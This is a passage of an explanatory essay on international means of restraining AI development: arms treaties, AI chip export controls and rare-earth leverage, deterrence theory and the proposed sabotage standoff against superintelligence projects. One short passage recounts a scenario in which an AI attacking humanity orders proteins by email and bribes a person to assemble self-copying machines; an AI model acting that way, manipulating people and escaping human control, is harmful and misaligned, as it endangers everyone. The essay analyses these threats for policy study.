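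Adding inspectors to the convention would help less than it would for many other treaties. Whether work is banned depends on its purpose, which an inspector has to infer, since a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A weapons program can also be small, and germs in a sealed laboratory leave no trace in the atmosphere. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing partly that it would not catch cheats.

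### A rule without agreement: autonomous weapons

Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, although it had no means of checking who was complying. Efforts to control autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets by themselves, have not yet produced a signed treaty. The core of the proposed rule is that no machine should kill without human control and someone accountable. Diplomats still have to agree on what counts as control, but people can understand the idea without specialist knowledge.

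Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted formal negotiations that would produce a draft treaty on autonomous weapons in 2027. The chair of the relevant committee proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). In late October, 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution. The review conference in Geneva then ended on November 21, 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Accounts differ on who was responsible. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) names Russia.

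Part of the trouble is that the talks take place under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a negotiation from starting. The willing countries could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties.

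The 163 votes may not be close to a tipping point. That depends on what share of the countries able to build the best autonomous weapons join, and those countries have the most to give up. An arms ban can also reverse the effect that each new member has on outsiders. Staying out of the Montreal Protocol became more costly as others joined, because the outsider lost customers. But a country that keeps a weapon its rivals have given up may gain an advantage, which grows with each rival that disarms. Unless members find some other way to penalize outsiders, t is then negative, and more signatures make staying out more attractive.

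### What people had to understand, and who they were

No single person had to understand all of the Montreal Protocol. Atmospheric chemists had to know what chlorine does to ozone, and industrial chemists had to know whether substitutes would work. Ministers needed a rough idea of what a switch would cost their country and a guess about what other governments would do. Customs officers needed a list of goods. Nobody had known about the chemical mechanism before 1974, but other scientists could test it once Molina and Rowland had explained it.

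Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The cuts they agreed to were too small to stop chlorine in the stratosphere from rising. These shortcomings were tolerable because ozone loss was gradual and the parties could tighten the rules later, so they needed much less foresight. If a single violation of a treaty could cause irreparable harm, the parties could not rely on later revisions, and whoever checked the treaty beforehand would have to be right about far more.

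Western governments understood the ban on biological weapons but did not know what was happening in certain Soviet buildings. They learned this from a defector and could not have learned it by studying the treaty more closely. The leading military powers have said fairly openly that they want fewer restrictions on autonomous weapons, so this kind of ignorance is not the main obstacle in those talks.

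In each of these failures, somebody refused or cheated, which counts against Yudkowsky's inference from "humans cannot do it" to "humans lack the facts". Governments are most likely to misjudge how other governments will behave. A minister who fully understands a treaty may still be badly mistaken about whether 30% or 50% of the others will join.

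## Chokepoints: how control of one supplier or component controls an industry

Someone who controls a chokepoint can affect people who depend on it without their agreement, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

Suppose thirty companies make cameras. They buy lenses from six workshops, and all six workshops buy their glass from one furnace. If the furnace's owner stops selling, all thirty companies run out of lenses, including those that have never heard of the furnace. If a second furnace had spare capacity, the workshops would switch to it, and both owners would have to refuse to sell to stop the industry. If there is only one furnace and every camera also needs a shutter from a single factory, the furnace owner and the shutter maker can each stop the industry alone.

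### What a refusal costs the buyer

The harm from a supplier's refusal to sell depends on how much of the buyer's output relies on the chokepoint, how much more a substitute costs, and how long it takes to get one. Suppose a manufacturer earns $100 million a month, $80 million of which depends on a part from one supplier. A substitute would take 24 months to develop and would then cost an extra $10 million a month. The table shows the manufacturer's losses over the five years after a refusal, in millions of dollars.

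| Situation | Lost while waiting | Extra cost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,920 | 360 | 2,280 |
| A second supplier already provides half the parts | 960 | 180 | 1,140 |
| The substitute takes only 3 months | 240 | 570 | 810 |
| The manufacturer started on the substitute 18 months before the refusal | 480 | 540 | 1,020 |

If the supplier earns $5 million a month from the part, it gives up $300 million over the five years and costs its customer more than seven times as much. The last row shows how the supplier can lose this advantage. A manufacturer that sees the refusal coming starts on a substitute early, so the longer a supplier threatens before acting, the less harm it can do. The example leaves out stockpiles, smuggling and revenge, all of which matter in practice.

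### Weaponized interdependence

Governments can use chokepoints that private companies built for profit. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that trade and finance tend to grow into networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it. It can also cut a rival off from the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, it could penalize foreign companies with no presence in America, largely because so much of the world's finance runs through the country.

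A state also needs laws and institutions that let it order a cutoff. Farrell and Newman think the United States and its allies could cut a country out of the messaging system that banks use for transfers, if they agreed to do it. But the United States had no domestic institutions that would let it cut a country off from the internet, so it could only use the internet to gather information. Farrell and Newman argue against an older view, held by Robert Keohane, Joseph Nye and others, that dependence is usually mutual and that lopsided networks even out over time. The struggle over AI chips has provided some evidence for both views.

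### The AI chip supply chain

Making a leading AI chip requires a lithography machine that only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, sells. The machine prints circuit patterns on silicon using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that gives off this light, and very smooth mirrors direct it onto the silicon. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra told a US Senate subcommittee that chipmaking equipment is among the most complex technology humans have built. Chhabra works for the AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants strict controls, but this claim is not controversial.

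TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the part of the chip that calculates. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, cannot buy them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power available for AI, estimates that TSMC fits about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area.

The calculating part of an AI chip sits idle waiting for data unless it has high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips, beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips and supplies the software that programmers use to run them.

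These companies are more like the furnace and the shutter factory in the camera example than like two furnaces, because the finished chip cannot be made in its present form if any of the four stages is missing. Memory is the stage with the most alternatives, since a buyer refused by one of the three makers can try the other two.

### A simple rule for complicated machines

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and told sellers to expect a refusal. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the rules also covered the steps China might take next. Chinese companies might design their own chips, so the rules restricted chip design software. They might pay a foreign factory to make those chips, so the rules barred this at any factory in the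 world that used American technology, as all advanced factories do. They might build factories at home, or the equipment for those factories, so the rules also restricted equipment and its components.

The full regulations are long mostly because they define which items, buyers and uses they cover. Their central rule is that nobody may supply the covered items to the covered buyers without permission. Anyone can understand how this is supposed to slow Chinese AI development. The officials who wrote the regulations needed to know who buys what from whom and what a buyer could use instead, but not how to hit a falling droplet of tin with a laser.

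The 2022 US export rule covered only chips that both calculated very fast and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its leading chip with a slower connection, a gap the government closed in October 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that officials relied too much on connection speed, which manufacturers could easily adjust, and underestimated how far developers could get by using larger numbers of weaker chips. The threshold was easy to understand, but setting it well required engineers who knew how developers train AI.

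### Smuggled chips, rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese developers also obtained chips that the rules did cover. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022. The middle estimate, equal to 660,000 H100s, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

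Renting was easier, because a Chinese company can use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet without importing anything. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that the Chinese firm iFlyTek used banned Nvidia chips this way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance. Some Chinese companies may also have bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reported that this route opened after the Trump administration stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing rule in May 2025.

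The US government also loosened the controls on purpose. Before January 15, 2026, sellers who applied to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China could expect a refusal. From that date, the government considered their applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 was aimed mainly at renting computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, so even a fairly small facility can exceed it. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked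 sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

Each of these gaps is easy to understand, but companies had used most of them for years before officials closed them. The United States could tolerate learning this way because no single shipment was catastrophic.

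### What the controls have achieved

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units on satellite photographs and used the heat those units could remove to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

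Even this figure may overstate what China can make itself. Most of the chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI cites a teardown of one that contained South Korean memory and a processor die from TSMC. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of such parts in 2024 and 2025. However, the chips at one site are a poor guide to the total available to Chinese developers, which includes smuggled and rented chips.

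Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. It attributes much of the gap to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory and to SMIC's older manufacturing process, and the controls restrict access to both memory and more advanced manufacturing. With EUV machines and foreign memory, Huawei would very likely have made more chips, though nobody can observe how many more.

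The effect on AI models is less clear. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete cutoff, but the new rule only requires licenses. According to the same report, another developer, Z.AI, missed the planned November release of its next large model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' success in stopping others from training models on their models' answers, which is unrelated to chips.

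### China's rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets for cars, weapons and factory machinery. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners layer by layer, and rates China dominant in critical raw materials and the G7 and its partners dominant in semiconductors.

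Refining rare earths is dirty and difficult, but it relies on decades-old chemistry and is far simpler than building an EUV machine. China can still use its control of refining in much the same way, because other countries would need years to build enough refineries. A chokepoint's complexity therefore adds little to its owner's power, except that complicated things usually take longer to replace.

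Beijing has used this power partly in response to American controls. After Washington tightened its chip rules in December 2024, China quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, and within weeks some carmakers had to pause production. In late September, Washington extended its restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. On October 9, China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export certain products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed a similar power over foreign goods made with American technology.

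Washington then suspended its new ownership rule until November 9, 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. In exchange, China suspended its October controls and agreed to allow general exports of rare earths and several other minerals to American users. The main chip controls stayed in place. Anyone judging a plan that relies on a chokepoint therefore needs to know what the other side can withhold and to guess whether it will.

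Japan's experience shows how slowly such leverage can fade. After Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and in ways to use less of the metals. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade, so Japan still depended heavily on China.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

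Critics argued in 2022 that the chip controls would help Chinese chip designers. Chinese companies had bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia, so domestic designers had too few customers to improve. A ban would send Nvidia's Chinese customers to them. CSIS agreed with this reasoning for a ban on chips alone, but thought the restrictions on software and equipment addressed the problem.

Since then, Chinese buyers have switched suppliers on a large scale. Nvidia had 66% of China's market for AI chips in 2024, and analysts at the research firm Bernstein think this could fall to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The AI developer DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).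 That is about half the number of these chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, though Huawei has an interest in saying so.

Beijing has also encouraged the switch. It has told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad, and it was trying to build a domestic chip industry long before 2022. Some of Huawei's new customers might have switched even without the American controls.

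Market shares can also mislead. If a country that buys 90 foreign chips and makes 10 loses its foreign supply, its self-sufficiency rises from 10% to 100%, although it has a tenth as many chips. Defenders of the controls look at quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

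Epoch AI expects China to make much more high-bandwidth memory, shrinking Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures implies that Huawei would produce roughly 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year if it used only Chinese memory.

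So the controls have probably given Chinese firms more reason to develop their own chips, while leaving China with less computing power for now. Their long-term effect is harder to judge. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, but if it eventually does, it may have started sooner and spent more because of the controls. Rhodium Group's *All In*, written about the 2023 rules, describes the American policy as a bet that time and innovation favor the United States. The policy could appear to succeed for a decade and still fail.

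### Delay and the acute risk period

The American controls slow Chinese developers but leave American ones free to buy as many chips as they can afford. They were not meant to end the acute risk period. To stop every developer, the governments that control ASML, TSMC and Nvidia would have to agree to cut off their own companies and allies too. The same few suppliers could then help governments track chips to verify a treaty.

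Yudkowsky's objection that GPUs are already everywhere is weaker while production is growing fast. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the country had about two million at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is more than ten times that. A developer who got no new chips would soon be far behind those who did. But the old chips would still work, and a developer far behind the leader could still build a lethal AI if they had enough computing power for it.

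Better software lowers the amount of computing power that AI needs, and a chip ban does not stop that. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model match others roughly three to four times its size, according to The Business Times. Developers who cannot get more chips have a strong reason to look for such improvements, and once they publish one, anybody with enough old chips can use it.

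## Deterrent threats: how an act that is never carried out can restrain a rival

A chip embargo slows developers whether or not they know about it, but a deterrent threat has no effect on someone who has not heard it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with kidnapping. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the victim's friends or relatives, so a law that confined them all as soon as a kidnapping occurred might make the crime unprofitable. (Schelling admits that this may be impractical.)

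Deterrence is the clearest case of power that depends on being understood, because the rival has to know what is forbidden and what will follow if it disobeys. It doesn't need to understand how the weapon works. A government that has seen a bomb go off can fear it without knowing the physics. But a threat too intricate for any informed person to follow would fail, because the rival's leaders could not follow it either.

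### Commitment and credibility

Some threats only announce what someone would do anyway, as when a shopkeeper promises to match a competitor's price cuts. Schelling is more interested in threats that nobody would want to carry out. For example, a driver might threaten to ram any car that does not give way. If another driver refuses to give way, ramming would damage both cars and gain nothing, so the other driver can ignore the threat if they realize this.

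A threat has *credibility* if its target believes that the threatener can and will carry it out. A *commitment* is a step the threatener takes beforehand to make the threat credible, usually by making it damaging or impossible to back down. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, lists three methods: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. A government uses the first when it stations a small force of soldiers with no way to escape, because they will have to fight if the enemy comes. It uses the second when it stakes its reputation on a threat, although this works only if others can see whether it backed down. It uses the third when it puts its forces on alert near a border, which raises the chance of a war that nobody chose.

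Losing options can strengthen someone's position. If two drivers are heading for a collision and one visibly speeds up until he can no longer stop, only the other can prevent the crash.

Schelling also thought that a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgment about when it applies. Once a rival has crossed the line, the threat has failed, and both sides would rather avoid the punishment. If the line is vague, they can agree that nobody crossed it, and a rival who foresees this will not take the threat seriously. The threatener may therefore have to forbid something visible but harmless in itself, such as carrying a weapon. Schelling also suggests attaching small penalties to small steps, so that a man who wants to kick a dog would face a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it. The rival must also believe that it will be safe if it complies, or it will have no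 reason to comply.

### How likely the punishment must be

Suppose a rival that goes ahead with a project is punished with probability q. Punishment ends the project, and the rival loses K. Otherwise the project succeeds, and the rival gains G. Its expected gain from going ahead is (1 − q) × G − q × K, while holding back gains and loses nothing. Holding back is therefore better when the expected gain is negative, which happens when q is greater than G/(G + K).

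| What the punishment does | G | K | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the rival's country | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Costs as much as the project would gain | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Only wrecks the project | 100 | 20 | 83% |

Punishment happens only if the threatener notices the project, decides to act and succeeds. If these three steps are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 22% to deter the rival in the first case and just over 94% in the last. If each has a probability of 90%, the probability of punishment, q, is only 73%, so a rival that stands to lose only its project goes ahead.

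Deterrence is harder when the threatener might mistakenly punish a rival that behaves. If the chance of that is r, q must exceed (G + r × K)/(G + K). With K at 10,000 and r at 5%, the threshold rises from 1% to about 6%. If the rival is as likely to be punished when it behaves as when it doesn't, the threat gives it no reason to behave.

The rival may also lose something by holding back, for example if a competitor gets ahead. If that loss is L, q must exceed (G + L)/(G + K). An L of 20 hardly matters when K is 10,000. When K is also 20, the threshold is 100%, so even certain punishment would give the rival no reason to stop.

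The model assumes that leaders weigh possible losses and how likely they are. Schelling remarks that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. Also, q affects the rival's choice only through the rival's beliefs, so a country with excellent weapons and firm intentions can still fail to deter.

### Nuclear deterrence and the false alarm of 1983

The basic nuclear threat fits in one sentence: "If you destroy our cities, we will destroy yours." The threat can work even if the rival doubts that a president would retaliate for a country already in ruins, because the rival's loss would be so large that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

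A nuclear threat depends on an enormous apparatus. Nuclear powers keep submarines at sea so that some weapons would survive a surprise attack, and the United States and Russia watch for missiles with satellites and radar. Command and control, the system of people, codes and radio links that carries a launch order, must work immediately when the leader gives the order and never at any other time. These aims conflict because each extra safeguard against an unauthorized launch is one more thing that could fail during an attack.

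Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glare of rocket engines. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

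Even a perfect understanding of nuclear deterrence would not have revealed that sunlight on clouds could look like a missile launch to a satellite. Finding that fault beforehand required engineers who knew the satellites. But Petrov caught the error partly because he understood deterrence and reasoned that an attacker facing retaliation would not begin with only five missiles.

The Soviet "dead hand" system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to transmit launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. It made retaliation more likely, but the Soviet government kept it secret, so it could hardly make Americans expect retaliation more. According to Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, one purpose was to reduce the pressure Soviet leaders felt to launch on an unclear warning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk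 of an AI Race*, treat it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence could explain this, but so could a fair amount of luck. Rendall and colleagues say nuclear deterrence is nearly certain to fail eventually. That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero. For example, a 1% risk each year gives a 63% chance of failure within a century.

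### A threat to sabotage superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrent for AI. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even disabling their nuclear weapons. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try to build one. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction" (MAD).

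The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the bottom gives the rival a chance to back down, much as Schelling recommends. The three authors also want states to announce what would provoke them, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see inside those centres.

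Proponents of deterrence by sabotage present the standoff partly as already emerging, since states can already spy on and disrupt one another's AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that leading data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find it unclear whether the original paper predicts this standoff or recommends it. If states already have the means and motive for sabotage, we would also expect some of them to be threatening it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why no such threats are visible, nor any sabotage beyond export controls. Secrecy might explain the lack of visible sabotage but not the lack of visible threats, since a rival has to know about a threat to be deterred by it.

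MIRI also distinguishes deterrence by *denial*, which threatens to make the forbidden project fail, from deterrence by *punishment*, which threatens to leave the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. The lower rungs of the ladder are denial. The rival loses only the project, as in the case where K is 20, so the threat works only if the rival is more than 83% sure of being stopped. The top rung raises K, but it also risks a major war, which makes the threat harder to believe.

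### Lines that are hard to see

The main example of a forbidden act is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to react, because the same systems that do ordinary programming could switch to designing their successors. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state can move toward a recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to react.

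Outsiders can see mostly hardware. Satellite photographs of a site like Huawei's at Horinger don't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that better algorithms can matter as much as more chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Arnold also imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. In the model, such mistakes raise r, which makes good behavior less worthwhile.

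Under the proposal, states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that would be deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But K in that example is the harm of a nuclear strike, so even a slight suspicion that it had crossed the line would give a rival reason to stop. If the threat is only to wreck a project, the rival would have to be nearly certain it had crossed the line. Hendrycks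 and Khoja add that states could make their lines clearer over time through talks and early, limited acts of sabotage.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Even a state that detected a forbidden project might be unable to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could spread their computing over many sites, hide it underground or rebuild after an attack. MIRI notes that developers can restore a copy of a model saved before the sabotage. It also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but not stopping them. The sample is small, as MIRI acknowledges, and real sabotage might have different results.

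In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more favorable to deterrence but also expect it to slow AI development without halting it permanently. They warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research institute RAND, objects that a state that stops its own project loses the program, just as it would through sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply. In the model, L then equals K, and no chance of punishment is high enough to deter the state. The objection is weaker if both sides stop, because a state that expects its rival to stop as well has less to fear from holding back. But each side then also has to believe that the other will stop, and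 neither can easily see what the other is doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the policy would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to spend money on defenses instead of research. It might also avoid the most dangerous methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. These are reasonable grounds to expect delay, but a delayed project can still produce a lethal AI.

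### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The states most likely to build a superintelligence have nuclear weapons, so they can deter rivals from sabotaging their projects. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy review of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

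Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they don't rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AIs were evidently improving themselves very fast.

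Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments begin to understand superintelligence. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that threatens to sabotage it is defending itself. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their policy.

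Mazarr thinks the policy would add to that danger because it reverses what made the Cold War fairly stable. A country whose submarines could survive an attack could wait until it was sure that an attack had happened. Under MAIM, a country has to act on a forecast and strike before its rival finishes, because if it waits for proof it may be too late. Mazarr calls the likely result a "hair-trigger" balance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on striking first, but they think it is a mistake to judge the policy by the standards of retaliation. Their reply answers the charge that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't resolve the problem that countries would have to act in haste.

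### Protecting AI projects or keeping them vulnerable

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to make American AI infrastructure more resilient and to develop defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

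Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others could see as a serious escalation, but in Mazarr's plan the same hardening would be reassuring. Which view is right depends largely on how quickly superintelligence would give one side an advantage. Neither RAND plan would end the acute risk period, and Frelinger and Mueller say theirs does not aim to restrict the pace of AI progress.

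MIRI would keep deterrence but apply it much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This follows Schelling's advice to forbid something visible, even if it is harmless in itself. States could adopt such a threat on their own or write it into a treaty as an enforcement clause. Restricting chips in this way would also delay useful AI.

### Judging a rival's mind

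Some of the uncertainty about MAIM is physical and involves only mechanisms that people can understand. Engineers could study how much computing power a cyberattack would disable and how quickly a developer could recover, although governments would keep the best evidence secret.

Deterrence also depends on what a few leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, while Hendrycks and Khoja think American and Chinese security analysts already see what is at stake. If a government thinks little of superintelligence and values the project at 5, a threat to destroy something worth 20 works once the chance of punishment passes 20%. If it believes superintelligence means world domination and values the project at 100, the same threat works only if that chance is 83% or more. The threat of sabotage therefore deters skeptics most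 easily, but they are also the least likely to race. The threatening state, however, must take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it.

Leaders can change their minds within days and have reasons to hide what they think. An AI might still predict their reactions to a threat better than diplomats can. People could compare its forecasts with past crises, but none of those involved a superintelligence, and the only direct test would be to make the threat.

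## New engineering and whether humans can check it

People can often test a new device by building a small one and seeing what it does, because whether a machine works, unlike whether a threat works, doesn't depend on what people believe about it. However, an AI might base the device on physics, chemistry or biology that its users don't know. Treaties, embargoes and threats don't have to rely on such unfamiliar science, so the argument that a pivotal act must be opaque is strongest for new engineering.

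### Why Yudkowsky's example is a nanomachine

Burning all the world's GPUs, as in Yudkowsky's example, would require finding them without their owners' help and finishing before anyone could organize a defense. Self-copying machines about the size of bacteria could do this in principle. If one gram of them doubled every hour and never ran short of material, they would weigh about a million tonnes after forty hours.

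Another point in MIRI's list describes how an AI might build such machines, though in that scenario the AI is attacking humanity. It would email DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuade or bribe someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins would assemble themselves into a tiny factory, which would build tougher machines that run on sunlight and feed on elements in the air.

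No engineer has built anything like this, so nobody knows which designs would work or how the others would fail. Machines built to hunt GPUs would also have to work everywhere, including in deserts, ventilation ducts and human lungs, whereas a factory robot arm handles the same few parts all day. They would have to distinguish a GPU in a data centre from a similar chip in a hospital scanner.

Nobody could rehearse the operation either. AI systems usually become good at a task by failing at it many times, but Yudkowsky points out that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much. The attack would allow even fewer attempts. "You don’t get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs," he writes, because people would notice.

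Engineers could eventually learn which designs work. But they would still face the open environment and the lack of rehearsals, because both problems come from trying to destroy every GPU on Earth against the owners' wishes.

### The air conditioner in the thirteenth century

In point 36, Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They would see exactly how to build it and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the cooling depends on laws of physics they don't know. He says this makes it "magic" to them.

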